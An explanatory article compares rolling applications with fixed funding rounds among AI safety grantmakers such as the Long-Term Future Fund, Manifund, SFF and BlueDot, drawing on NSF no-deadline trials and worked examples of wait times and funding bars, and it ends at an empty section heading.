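# Rolling applications versus fixed funding rounds in AI safety grantmaking

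## How funders schedule applications and decisions

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm, and grants from private donors fund much of it. Under rolling applications, anyone can apply at any time, and the funder decides on a separate schedule for each application. In a funding round, the funder collects applications up to a deadline and decides on them together. AI safety funders have tried both, and several now mix the two. The choice affects how long applicants wait, whether they can count on a date, how well grantmakers can compare projects, and how much work grantmakers take on. Nobody has run a controlled comparison within AI safety, and most of the evidence is what grantmakers and applicants report about their own experience.

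### Who applies, and why dates matter to them

Most applicants are individuals or very small organisations. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years one of the field's main sources of small grants, often funded independent researchers and writers, event organisers, early-stage organisations and people trying to move into the field from other careers, according to Linch, calebp and Habryka's *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* (2024). The sums are modest. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000, as EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes it. (EA Funds is the grantmaking platform that housed the old fund and runs the new one.)

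For an individual, a grant of that size is a salary. If a researcher has to answer a PhD or job offer before the funder decides, they must accept it or turn it down without knowing whether they will get the grant. When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, it gave this as a reason for quick decisions, saying that people who cannot secure funding in time may choose a PhD, or a secure job that does less good. EA Funds was promoting its own speed, but applicants describe the same problem. In 2021 James Smith, an academic, asked the Long-Term Future Fund's managers whether they would commit money up to a year ahead. Traditional academic funders want applications long in advance, and an early commitment would have told Smith whether to keep applying to them as a backup.

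Lightcone Infrastructure, a software and community-building group, argued in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (2023) that each application can bring weeks or months of uncertainty. An organisation that wants to try something small may therefore wait months to start the trial, and months more to start the full project if the trial succeeds.

### Two choices and three arrangements

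A funder chooses separately when people may apply and when it will decide, but announcements often don't distinguish the two. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its form a "Rolling Application", and Lightcone Commons advertises "rolling applications". Both accept applications continuously but make most of their decisions in rounds.

With the two choices pulled apart, three arrangements cover nearly everything AI safety funders do:

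- Rolling applications: the form stays open and the funder decides on each application separately.
- Closed rounds: the form opens for a limited period, shuts at the deadline, and the funder then decides on the whole batch.
- Open form, batched decisions: the form never shuts, but decisions come only in rounds, so an application that misses one deadline waits for the next.

The remaining combination, a fixed deadline with rolling decisions, is rarer. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth about $10 million, had a deadline of 23 October 2026, but the foundation promised to assess applications as they arrived and make a final decision within eight weeks. This gave applicants a reason to apply early, which an ordinary round does not.

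### The funders

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants, totaling just under $35 million, between 2017 and its closure in August 2026. It used all three arrangements: funding rounds until June 2021, then rolling applications, then a trial of batched decisions with what Linch and colleagues called an "always-open application". Its managers stepped down to do other work. About $2.8 million of the remaining money goes to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million goes to the Transformative AI Fund (*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, 2026).

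The Transformative AI Fund, which backs early-stage projects, takes rolling applications. So does Manifund, a charity whose online platform lets anyone post a proposal. Much of the money there comes from regrantors, who each get a budget from a donor to spend at their own discretion. Manifund gave each of its 2025 regrantors at least $100,000, for grants of roughly $5,000 to $50,000.

Lightspeed Grants and ACX Grants have both run fixed funding rounds. Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone Infrastructure organised in 2023, accepted applications for 30 days. Its main funder was Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. ACX Grants is the grant programme of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten and supports many kinds of science and charity, including AI safety. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the programme funded 42 of 654 applications.

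The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant recommendations chiefly for Tallinn, keeps its application form open but makes decisions in batches. In its method, the S-Process, several evaluators state how much they value each additional dollar to each applicant, and an algorithm then divides the money. Lightcone Commons, which Lightcone Infrastructure launched in 2026, works the same way but lets many donors share one pool of applications and split the cost of the grants they agree on. Both also have a separate fast channel through which urgent projects can get money before the round ends.

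AI safety funding shrank abruptly in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the FTX Future Fund, one of the field's largest grantmakers, collapsed with it. Some grantees lost money they had been counting on, and many of them turned to the remaining funders.

### From application to money

Applicants spend much less time filling in the form than waiting for a decision. Astral Codex Ten's *Apply for an ACX Grant (2025)* estimates that the form takes 15 to 30 minutes, and Lightspeed Grants asked for one or two hours.

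In any kind of round, an application submitted early waits until the deadline with the rest of the batch, unless a fast channel picks it up. SFF (2026) does not recommend grants to individuals unless they have a fiscal sponsor, an established organisation that agrees to receive the money for them, so some applicants may need to arrange one before the deadline. Lightcone Commons accepts individuals without a sponsor and acts as the sponsor itself if the work counts as charitable.

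Evaluators next read the application, sometimes write or call with questions, and judge whether it clears the funding bar, which is the quality an application must reach given the money available. The funder then announces its decision. The time from submission to decision is the response time, the figure funders usually quote. It excludes the wait for payment, which is probably reasonable for many applicants. Jonas Vollmer wrote in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)* (2021) that most grantees care more about a definite decision than about the day the money arrives. That was a grantmaker's impression, and applicants without savings might care more about the payment date.

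After approving a grant, the funder still has to do due diligence, which means checking the recipient and confirming that it can lawfully pay. At the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021, this took about a week. Payment took up to 31 days more because the fund paid in monthly batches, and Vollmer put the typical time from decision to payment at three and a half weeks. A funder can thus make decisions on a rolling basis and still pay in batches. SFF quotes about 20 business days for charities, plus one to three months if a donor's giving account requires its own checks. Background checks on companies also take one to three months. Manifund, the quickest of the three, says it can, when needed, get money into a grantee's account less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant.

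The dates below are the ones each funder announced in advance.

| Round | Deadline | Decisions | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, second round of 2021 | 13 June 2021 | 9 July 2021 | no date announced |
| Lightspeed Grants | 6 July 2023 | around the start of August 2023 | no date announced |
| Long-Term Future Fund, early 2025 | 15 February 2025 | by 31 March 2025 | by 30 April 2025, for most grants |
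| ACX Grants | 15 August 2025 | by 1 October 2025 | by 1 November 2025 |
| SFF main round | 22 April 2026 | September 2026 | before the end of 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | 22 August 2026 | by 22 October 2026 | within a month of the decision |

Funding rounds take from 26 days to about five months to go from deadline to decision, so applicants can infer little about a funder's speed from the fact that it uses rounds. Funders also differ in how firmly they commit to their dates. Astral Codex Ten called its dates "a goal, not a promise". Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) tells applicants to expect their money within a month, but the participating funders commit only to sending it within two.

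### How long the average applicant waits

The table starts each clock at the deadline. An applicant's own wait starts earlier, on the day the project is ready and needs money. Suppose a funder holds equally spaced rounds with *g* days between deadlines and takes *p* days to decide after each one. If people become ready evenly through the year, some will be ready on the eve of a deadline and some the morning after, and the average person will wait half a gap for the next deadline. So

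average wait for a decision = *g*/2 + *p*

For example, EA Funds published a 2021 timetable for the Long-Term Future Fund with deadlines on 7 March, 13 June and 3 October 2021 and 6 February 2022, and a decision 26 days after each. The gaps between deadlines are 98, 112 and 126 days. The simple formula needs a small correction because more people become ready during a long gap than during a short one, so the long gaps get more weight in the average. Of everyone who becomes ready in those 336 days, 29% do so in the 98-day gap and wait 49 days on average for the deadline, 33% do so in the 112-day gap and wait 56 days, and 37.5% do so in the 126-day gap and wait 63 days. The overall average wait is about 57 days, and adding the 26 days of processing gives about 83 days to a decision.

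More than two thirds of that wait passes before the evaluators' 26 days begin. Halving the fund's processing time to 13 days would have cut the average wait by only 13 days, while doubling the number of rounds would have cut it by about 28. Waits also vary widely. Someone ready on 7 March would hear in 26 days, while someone who just missed the October deadline would wait 152.

The same arithmetic gives an average wait of three and a half months for Lightcone Commons, if it keeps to a round every three months and a decision two months after each deadline. SFF describes its rounds as annual and takes roughly five months from deadline to recommendations, so its average wait is about eleven months, although many successful applicants avoid most of that wait by getting quick grants outside the round. A rolling funder has no deadlines, so the average wait is the time it takes to decide. At the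 Long-Term Future Fund, rolling applications would have meant a longer wait than the planned rounds only if decisions took more than 83 days on average. The fund dropped its timetable of rounds in June 2021, within days of the second deadline.

The estimate of 83 days is probably higher than the time people actually lost, because it assumes that they become ready to apply evenly through the year. Applicants can plan around a known date. Someone who learns in the spring of a deadline on 3 October can finish a degree or give notice at work to fit it, and may lose no time. EA Funds published its deadlines through to the end of 2022, and a prospective applicant replied that this was very useful for planning. The fund also offered to evaluate time-sensitive applications sooner. The estimate better fits someone whose need for money arises without warning and who does not ask for special treatment.

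Applicants also often have no date for the next round to plan around. When asked in February 2025 when the Long-Term Future Fund's next round would be, a fund manager replied, "Not sure right now, but probably sometime next quarter," in the comments on *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round (closing on Saturday)* (2025). A would-be applicant to ACX Grants had expected the next round in December, as in the year before, and asked repeatedly when it would open. None of the answers in *When will ACX 2025 grant applications open?* named a month. Lightcone Commons had decided its first round by mid-November 2026, but its *Apply* page at that time gave no deadline for the second.

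A funder's response times can leave out the time applicants spend waiting to submit. Suppose a researcher is ready to apply on 20 June 2021 and gets a decision on 29 October, 131 days later. If the form is closed all summer and the researcher submits on the 3 October deadline, the response time is 26 days. If the form is always open and the researcher submits on 20 June, the response time is 131 days for the same decision on the same day. Response times therefore make closed rounds look faster than they are for applicants, compared with both rolling applications and an open form with batched decisions.

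Response times don't include people who give up before a round opens. In a reply to Vollmer's announcement, Josh Jacobson, a past grantee of the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote that he had known people who would have applied for a grant but found no round open and moved on to work they thought less valuable.

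## The case for taking applications at any time

The people Jacobson described are the main reason to keep a form open. Because they never applied, no funder can count them.

EA Funds made the fullest case for rolling applications when it launched the Transformative AI Fund. It wrote that opportunities rarely arrive on a schedule and that some projects may never happen unless money comes quickly. It applied this mainly to new organisations. Potential founders have to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job, so reliable early money should persuade more of them to try. A first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs. EA Funds also expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have known to ask for, and says it will find them by taking applications from anyone at any time.

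Public funding rounds and always-open forms both take applications from anyone, and both will turn up plenty of projects that no grantmaker had thought of. An always-open form adds only the people who can't or won't wait for the next deadline. Their number depends on how far apart the rounds are and whether other funders are open in the meantime.

Asya Bergal, who became chair of the Long-Term Future Fund in February 2021, thought these people mattered a great deal. Bergal pushed for the switch to rolling applications that June, crediting the idea to Ozzie Gooen. In 2023, Bergal guessed that the switch had been "a pretty big boost to the fund's impact", because the fund saw opportunities that funders with fixed rounds or narrower remits did not. This is one person's guess, and Bergal had championed the change. But Bergal had also read a large share of the applications, and was frank in the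 same reflections about what had gone wrong.

Individual cases are easier to find than totals. In October 2023 Joel Becker, one of Manifund's regrantors, paid Rob Long $7,200 to research AI consciousness for five weeks, when Long would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for signs relevant to its welfare, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. The case fits what supporters of quick funding say should happen. However, Manifund chose it from among its successes while raising money, and the grant seems to have depended more on Becker's freedom to act alone than on applications being open at any time.

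### Whether an open form brings in more applications

The Long-Term Future Fund's record seems at first to support Bergal. In 2020, with three rounds a year, the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023, with rolling applications, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. Applications roughly quadrupled while the number of grants grew almost eightfold, so the fund was not just receiving more hopeless applications.

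A lower funding bar may explain some of the growth in grants. In *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated that 28% of the grants the fund made earlier in 2022 would have failed the stricter bar it adopted at the end of that year. Removing 28% of all 263 grants would still leave about 190, more than five times the 2020 total.

The timing of the growth fits Bergal's view less well. The fund received about 18 applications a month in 2020 and 35 a month in the second half of 2021, just after the switch. It then received 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Rolling applications could explain the first doubling, but they don't easily explain the later growth, because the fund was already taking applications at any time in late 2021. Word of the change may have spread slowly, though.

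Even the first doubling had other possible causes. In the announcement that ended rounds, Vollmer also invited people to suggest grants for others and offered grants without public reporting. By December 2021 the fund had received large new donations, which may have drawn applicants too. After the FTX collapse, people who had lost other funding also applied.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities, has tried dropping deadlines on a much larger scale and received fewer proposals. It began with a small earth-science programme in 2012, then in April 2015 removed the twice-yearly deadlines from four more, covering subjects such as hydrology and sedimentary geology. Those four programmes received 804 proposals in 2014 and 327 in the 11 months after the change, according to a *Science* report excerpted in *Experiment shows eliminating deadlines dramatically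 reduces submissions* (2016). The monthly average fell from 67 to about 30.

The decline lasted, although some of that drop could have been temporary, because researchers may have hurried to meet the last deadline in January 2015. *Understanding the Use and Potential Effects of a No-Deadlines Approach* (Fox, Chandler and colleagues, 2022) reviewed NSF's internal analyses and found that proposals fell by 35% to 63%, depending on the programme. The largest fall was in hydrology, from about 240 proposals a year before the change to about 88 a year after it, excluding the transition year. In the programmes that had gone longest without deadlines, numbers stayed down for at least nine years.

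The reviewers rated all nine of the NSF before-and-after analyses as weak causal evidence, since other things might have changed at the same time. In *No-Deadlines Synthetic Control and Exploratory Outcomes Analysis*, Fesler and Fox (2022) tried to account for such changes in two polar research programmes. They compared each one with a weighted average of similar programmes that had kept their deadlines, choosing the weights so that the average closely tracked the polar programme in the years before it dropped its own. They then used the average to estimate how many proposals the programme would have received with deadlines. The polar programmes received 123 to 128 fewer proposals than estimated. Fesler and Fox chose these two programmes from twelve candidates after checking how well the earlier trends matched, ran no significance tests and called the result exploratory, though it agrees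 with the simpler comparisons.

A fall in proposals would matter little if only the weak ones disappeared, but the evidence on this is mixed. In NSF's engineering programmes, the share of proposals in the lowest category fell from 35% to 30% and the share in the highest rose from 13% to 15%. In biology, the share in the top category fell from about 29% to 22% over two years. In a cybersecurity programme, the share with the worst ratings rose from 6% to 14%. The mix of applicants by sex, race and career stage hardly changed, although two of the analyses found that proposals came from fewer institutions.

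This may not fully apply to AI safety. Most NSF applicants are academics with jobs, who can put off the considerable work of writing a research proposal until a deadline makes them do it. Fox and colleagues cite a survey of 215 Australian researchers whose main health funder had one deadline a year, in March. Although the researchers knew the date in advance, 88% restricted their holidays during the application season. An independent AI safety researcher whose savings are running out has a more pressing reason to apply, and a form that takes an hour or two is much easier to finish. NSF was also often trying to reduce its workload, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund had new money to give away.

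The NSF trials make it risky to credit rolling applications with the Long-Term Future Fund's growth, because the best available evidence indicates that removing deadlines lowers the number of applications when little else changes. But the trials don't show that rolling applications reduced demand at the fund. Bergal's claim could still be true, because an open form might lose some people who needed a deadline to get started and gain others who couldn't wait for one, and the second group might have better projects. Neither NSF nor the fund has published anything that would settle the question.

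### How long applicants waited

When the Long-Term Future Fund dropped its fixed rounds, it aimed to evaluate most applications within 21 days and all of them within 42. It hoped to answer urgent ones within days. Bergal and colleagues reported that its median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, so the fund missed its 21-day target on more than half of applications.

The mean wait was much longer. Bergal put it at 54 days across all the fund's applications, but warned that the figure was unstable. The mean and the median cover different periods, but in 2023 another of the fund's managers recalled similar figures from memory, with a median of about a month and a mean of two months. A mean so far above the median implies that the slow cases were very slow. If half of the applicants heard within 29 days and the overall average was 54, the other half must have waited at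 least 79 days on average, nearly twice the 42-day limit. If the quicker half averaged 15 days, the slower half averaged 93.

The real waits may have been even longer, because such an average normally leaves out applications that are still unanswered. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the fund posted its updates, suggested a better measure: look only at applications at least three months old, state how many are still unanswered, and give the 20th, 50th, 80th and 95th percentiles of the waiting times.

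Rolling applications probably got the average applicant an answer sooner than rounds would have, even while the fund was struggling. The wait was 54 days, whereas under the fund's 2021 timetable it would have averaged about 83 days, counting the wait for the next deadline, and that assumes the managers could have handled the much larger batches of 2022 in the same 26 days. But applicants no longer knew roughly when a decision would come, which made it harder to plan. Someone applying in 2022 might hear back in two weeks or in three months.

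This was hardest on people with urgent requests, who were supposed to gain most from the change. Bergal wrote that the fund could not reliably answer them in time. The application form had included a warning that the fund might lack the capacity to do so, which Bergal replaced with a stronger warning and a suggestion to apply to other funders as well. The fund still met many urgent deadlines, and Bergal still thought people with urgent requests should apply. On part of its website, the fund continued to promise an answer within eight weeks.

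An open form also doesn't guarantee that anyone is reading the applications. In 2025, after a pause in grantmaking, EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update* announced the Long-Term Future Fund was prioritizing registered charities. Individuals could still apply but had to allow extra time.

### Why the fund slowed down

Bergal's main explanation was that the fund relied on people with other jobs. Most managers worked for it three to ten hours a week. Under rounds, they could plan for the same busy period and then return to their other work. With rolling applications, each one had its own due date, and managers had to put in steady hours all year. That was difficult because their hours varied and they had no boss at the fund to hold them to a schedule.

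The change also affected how the managers made decisions. By 2023 most applications had only one manager looking at them, with the chair as a second reader. Bergal also assigned applications and kept track of the dates, and so became a bottleneck. Managers rarely discussed grants with one another. In Bergal's words, the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

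Public reports also became less frequent. The fund had published three a year, one for each round. In December 2021 a reader noticed that nothing had appeared since April, and another inferred from the $2.5 million balance on the fund's web page that it had stopped making grants. Vollmer replied that the fund and a sister fund had made dozens of grants since their last reports, and that the payout total on the page counted only grants already reported. He said reports would continue about three times a year, but the report Bergal and colleagues published in 2023 covered sixteen months. Bergal had stopped requiring detailed reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. Rounds had given the fund an obvious time to publish reports, though they would not have made the reports easier to write.

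Rolling applications were only one of the causes. Several managers left to focus on their other work, and the fund had trouble hiring replacements, especially in technical AI safety. After FTX collapsed, applications rose, each decision became harder because less money was available, and one manager was busy with the aftermath. Bergal said the fund was least reliable in the eight months after the collapse, when it had already been taking rolling applications for well over a year. In mid-2023 the fund also put about the bottom 40% of the grants above its funding bar on hold until it could raise more money, so faster evaluation would not have helped those applicants.

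Most likely, rolling applications left a part-time team with less slack, and the surge in applications and the shortage of money then overwhelmed it. But these causes aren't fully separate, so anyone who credits rolling applications with bringing in hundreds of extra applications should also count the work of evaluating them.

Bergal suggested hiring a full-time chair and returning to rounds as possible remedies. Another manager said the fund should return to rounds if it could not hire more full-time staff. The fund tried rounds again in early 2025.

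### Full-time staff

The Transformative AI Fund, by contrast, aims to accept applications all year. EA Funds has given it a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis Foundation. EA Funds also set out to hire a programme officer who would spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking. Full-time staff can work through a steady flow of applications, which addresses Bergal's complaint.

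NSF's experience gives the idea some support. It has permanent programme staff, and every analysis that measured how long proposals spent with the agency found a drop after NSF removed deadlines, from 2% in the small programme that removed them first to 24% in the cybersecurity programme. But NSF was also receiving fewer proposals, so staff had less to do. It also still needs outside reviewers, who have other jobs, as the Long-Term Future Fund's managers did. NASA, which also runs programmes without due dates, handles this by asking reviewers to join a panel for a set period. A part-time fund could do the same without bringing back deadlines.

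Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund when it closed in August 2026, accepts that dedicated staff are better at processing large numbers of small grants. But he doubts that full-time grantmaking helps people develop deep views about the field. The old fund had deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded. If he is right, the new fund may process applications faster but judge them somewhat less well. He also gave legal difficulty as a reason for closing. Grants to individuals and companies took up a disproportionate amount of time, and hiring more evaluators would not remove that work, though EA Funds is trying to streamline it. Parikh still wanted to preserve a well-known place where individuals could apply at any time without an introduction, and he now advises the new fund.

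It is too early to tell whether full-time staff will be enough. At the launch, EA Funds declined to promise response times and warned that the first few months would be slower. It said it would publish figures in quarterly reports, the first by the end of 2026. That report does not appear to be out as of early December.

### Letting one person decide, and keeping grants small

Manifund gets its speed by letting applicants choose how long they have to raise money. Applicants state in their public proposals the minimum they need and a deadline for raising it. Manifund explains that the project gets the money if donors and regrantors together offer that much in time. But no regrantor has to respond, and a proposal that interests nobody can expire without anyone having rejected it.

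Regrantors have this freedom by design. Manifund wants them to spend at least five hours a month on the work, less than many of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers spent. They can still act quickly because each can approve a grant alone and has no queue to clear. Manifund recommends them for small, urgent needs such as computing, travel or a key hire, and says that slower funders with more money are better suited to organisations' yearly budgets.

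The speeds that these funders publish are hard to compare because they start the clock at different points.

| Funder | Time | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, January 2022 to April 2023 | 29 days (median) | application |
| Manifund regrants, 2023 | under two weeks (expected) | after a first conversation with a regrantor |
| Manifund regrants, 2025 | under a week when needed, including payment | regrantor's recommendation |
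| BlueDot Rapid Grants, 2026 | about 5 days (average) | application |

Neither of Manifund's figures includes the time it takes to get a regrantor interested. When Manifund launched the programme in 2023, its regrantors had had their budgets for a few weeks and were making grants more slowly than it expected. Manifund has since grown, and counts 520 funded projects and $18 million paid out, including $5.64 million through regrantors. It no longer expects an open platform to be enough by itself. *Why self fund your regranting* describes its plan to look for people who should apply, perhaps with paid scouts or a database of everyone in AI safety.

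BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, aims to answer everyone who applies. Its *Rapid Grants* programme offers up to $20,000 for AI safety or biosecurity projects. People can apply at any time of year, and the form takes about 15 minutes. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,362 of these grants, worth $4.3 million. When it had made only 77, it was already aiming for a decision in about five working days. It has therefore kept roughly the same speed while making many times more grants, which is the best evidence in the field that a rolling programme need not slow down as it grows.

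But BlueDot's rapid grants are easier to decide on than most of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants. They average about $3,200, against about $35,000 at that fund in 2022–23, so a mistake costs much less. BlueDot also favours people from its own courses and the surrounding community, some of whom it already knows. For two kinds of larger grant, between $20,000 and $200,000, BlueDot's *Grants* gives a decision time of about four weeks. That is almost exactly the Long-Term Future Fund's median with its part-time managers, so much of the speed of rapid grants probably comes from their small size.

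## The case for deciding in rounds

The Long-Term Future Fund announced its return to rounds in December 2024, after three and a half years of rolling applications. Linch and colleagues hoped that a round would let the fund reset its funding bar, show donors more clearly what their money achieved, and give applicants a predictable date. Over the previous year, they wrote, the number of promising projects had grown, while funding for many of them had become scarcer and less flexible. The old bar was therefore probably too low, but the fund needed to see the new applications to tell by how much.

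Applicants gained certainty but could wait longer for a decision. Someone who applied on the deadline of 15 February 2025 would wait up to 44 days, compared with a median of 29 days under rolling applications in 2022 and early 2023. Someone who applied on the day of the announcement could wait 101 days. The fund also had a backlog. It aimed to reply by 1 February to everyone already waiting, but it expected to defer most of the promising applicants to the round. People with urgent projects could use a fast track, but the fund set a substantially higher bar there.

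The deadline didn't remove all uncertainty. For weeks the application page included a rule that grants had to end by 31 August 2025. A fund manager announced on 11 February that the fund had lifted the rule, but on 14 February, the day before the deadline, an applicant still found the old date on the form.

Caleb Parikh's account of the fund's closure, in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, does not discuss how the trial went.

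### Knowing where to set the bar

The Long-Term Future Fund says its bar for funding falls as it raises more money. Under rolling applications, the fund must set that bar by predicting both its future income and the quality of applications it hasn't seen. If it decides in rounds, it has already received the applications it is comparing and knows roughly what it can spend.

To see how much this knowledge is worth, suppose a funder can afford three equal grants, and nine applications arrive in this order, with quality scores of 6, 9, 5, 7, 8, 4, 9, 8 and 7. In a round, the funder picks the best three. Under rolling applications, it funds each application that meets its quality bar until the money runs out.

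| Method | Scores funded | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Round | 9, 9, 8 | 26 |
| Rolling, bar of 9 | 9, 9 | 18, with one grant unspent |
| Rolling, bar of 8 | 9, 8, 9 | 26 |
| Rolling, bar of 7 | 9, 7, 8 | 24 |

With a bar of 8, the rolling funder does as well as the round, though it is slightly lucky. Four applications score 8 or more, and the funder takes the first three. If the last of the four had been a 9, the total would have been 25. Across all possible orders, the total averages 25.5 with a bar of 8 and 24 with a bar of 7. A funder that already knows the right bar therefore gains very little from a round, but one that has to guess can gain much more.

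A bar set too high is easier to fix than one set too low. A funder that starts with a bar of 9 and lowers it to 8 after the seventh application still reaches 26. A funder that starts with a bar of 7 has spent everything by the fifth application, with a 9 and an 8 still to come. The Long-Term Future Fund was in a similar position in 2022, before it raised its bar. But rounds would not have solved that problem, because a fund comparing applications in a spring 2022 round still would not have known that FTX would collapse in November.

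The example also treats the scores as exact. One evaluator's 7 may be another's 9, and errors of that size could easily outweigh a gain of two points. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), a post of advice to a new grantmaker, argues that choices near the bar matter little. Finding a project ten times as good as the marginal grant and moving $1 million to it gains $9 million in value, while correctly approving a $1 million project that is 1.5 times as good gains only $500,000. If that is right, a funder should care more about finding exceptional projects than about ranking those near the bar.

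Running out of money early is worse when some projects are exceptional, though. If the second 9 in the example had been a 90, the funder with a bar of 7 would have had nothing left when it arrived. A real funder would probably ask its donors for more money or refer the applicant to another funder.

### A date to plan around

JJ Hepburn, in *Uncommon career advice*, argued from an applicant's point of view that certainty matters more than speed. Hepburn would rather expect a decision in 90 days and get it in 85 than expect it in 30 and get it in 35. Hepburn thinks publishing average response times makes things worse. An applicant who has waited five days longer than the median doesn't know whether to send a reminder, since the answer might come tomorrow or in another month.

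Hepburn had run AI Safety Support, which ran out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on its application. A few days after announcing the closure, Hepburn learned that the fund had delayed because it was short of money, and that it would already have rejected a project that fell below its normal bar. A few weeks before Hepburn learned this, a donor who could have paid for another year had hesitated, assuming that the fund knew of some problem with the organisation. If Hepburn had known the real reason then, the donor might have given the money.

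In a round with a fixed budget and a firm date, the fund would have had to give Hepburn an answer. But the fund could also have explained the delay in an email, and Hepburn thinks better communication would have greatly improved the experience however long the decision took. This example is therefore only partly an argument for rounds.

In Hepburn's design, a fund would collect applications and donations for 90 days, then close both and rank the applicants against one another. It would promise decisions by a date that was "embarrassingly achievable". Afterwards it would tell applicants and donors how much people had requested and how much it had granted, so they could estimate how much more money the field could use. This is a fairly concrete version of the feedback to donors that Linch and colleagues wanted.

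Hepburn also applied more often to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) than to the Long-Term Future Fund, mostly because SFF had deadlines. Hepburn wrote that many people put off applying and some never apply. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with the fall in proposals after the US National Science Foundation removed its deadlines. Hepburn also found rejection easier to accept in a round because the funded projects had competed for the same money at the same time.

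A commenter in the same thread, apparently one of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantmakers, disagreed, saying that many of the fund's most valuable grants needed very quick decisions and that some applications took far longer to evaluate than others. If the fund used rounds, the commenter argued, it would answer the easy applications much later than necessary and have to reject some that might be good but were hard to evaluate. Hepburn agreed that people sometimes need money quickly, but thought separate funders should serve them. Hepburn argued that a funder with a single form for every kind of applicant can't tell any of them what to expect.

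The delay to easy cases seems avoidable, because a funder can reject clearly unsuitable applications as soon as it reads them and approve excellent ones before ranking the rest. Hard cases are more of a problem. The funder can hold them for the next round, but if rounds are a year apart, many applicants will have moved on.

### ACX Grants and the hard cases

ACX Grants ran into this problem in 2025, when it funded 42 of its 654 applications. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that many of the other 612 applicants had great ideas. Some missed out because his team couldn't evaluate their proposals in enough depth to feel comfortable supporting them, and others because of conflicts of interest or lack of money. Alexander didn't give numbers for each reason, so it's hard to know how many good projects the programme lost because it didn't have enough time.

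The team drew up a shortlist, and volunteer experts reviewed it, discussed the proposals and helped choose the final grants. The volunteers covered subjects from animal welfare to forecasting, and Alexander named three who covered AI. Outside consultants also helped. About 100 more people offered their time, but the team did not call on them because no grant clearly matched their expertise.

Busy specialists are probably easier to recruit for a few weeks than to keep available all year. In Bergal's account of the Long-Term Future Fund's workload, this is also the main advantage of rounds. But the experts at ACX Grants concentrated on the shortlist, so most applicants were probably rejected at an earlier, quicker stage. Even with all the applications in hand at once, the team didn't have time to study every one.

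How well rounds work depends heavily on how many applications each one draws. The Long-Term Future Fund's rounds drew roughly 50 applications each when Bergal joined in 2020, according to Bergal's *reflections on my time on the long term future fund*. At the 2022–23 application rate, three rounds a year would have meant about 290 applications per round. Managers would have known when to expect this work, but the schedule would not have reduced it.

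Alexander expects the next ACX Grants round to begin in late 2026 or early 2027. Anyone whose proposal was too hard to assess in 2025 will have waited more than a year for another chance.

### How the S-Process works

SFF has the most elaborate method of comparing applications. The "S" stands for "simulation", because evaluators and funders can see how the money would be divided under many different assumptions before they commit to anything. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes it, the process runs roughly as follows:

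1. Each evaluator states, for each application they assess, how much value each further dollar would have. This gives a curve, which usually falls as the project receives more money.
2. An algorithm takes the evaluators in turn. On each turn it gives some of that evaluator's money to the project where, by that evaluator's curves, the next dollar is worth most.
3. The evaluators look at the resulting grants, vote on what to discuss, and revise their curves. They can repeat this until the end of their last meeting.
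4. The funders draw similar curves for the evaluators, to show how much they value letting each one direct more money.
5. The funders can adjust the final amounts, and may also make grants that the process didn't recommend.

An invented example shows the effect of taking turns. Two evaluators, A and B, each have $20,000 to give away in $10,000 slices. The table lists how much each evaluator values a project's first, second and third slice.

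| Project | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 6, 4 | 9, 5, 4 |
| Y | 8, 3, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Z | 0, 0, 0 | 7, 4, 2 |

A goes first and funds X, which A values at 10. B values X's next slice at only 5, so B funds Z at 7. A then funds Y at 8, and B gives X its second slice at 5. X ends with $20,000, and Y and Z get $10,000 each. If the funder had averaged the two sets of values and bought the best four slices, X would have received $30,000, Y $10,000 and Z nothing.

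Z gets money because one evaluator is enthusiastic, even though the other thinks it is worthless. SFF intends this, and says the system generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund over projects that everyone likes. This may suit a field in which experts disagree about what will work, but it also means one evaluator's bad judgement can get a poor project funded. Funders protect against this mainly by giving that evaluator less money to direct.

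The S-Process depends on having a batch of applications, because an evaluator can't judge what another dollar for one applicant is worth without knowing what else that dollar could fund. A batch also makes it easier to coordinate with other funders. In 2023, SFF waited for Lightspeed Grants to settle its amounts, then took them into account to avoid overfunding people who had applied to both.

But applicants know only the date, not how much they might receive. The funders set the total budget and each evaluator's share only at the end. Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that even the evaluators have little idea beforehand how much each applicant will receive.

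### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

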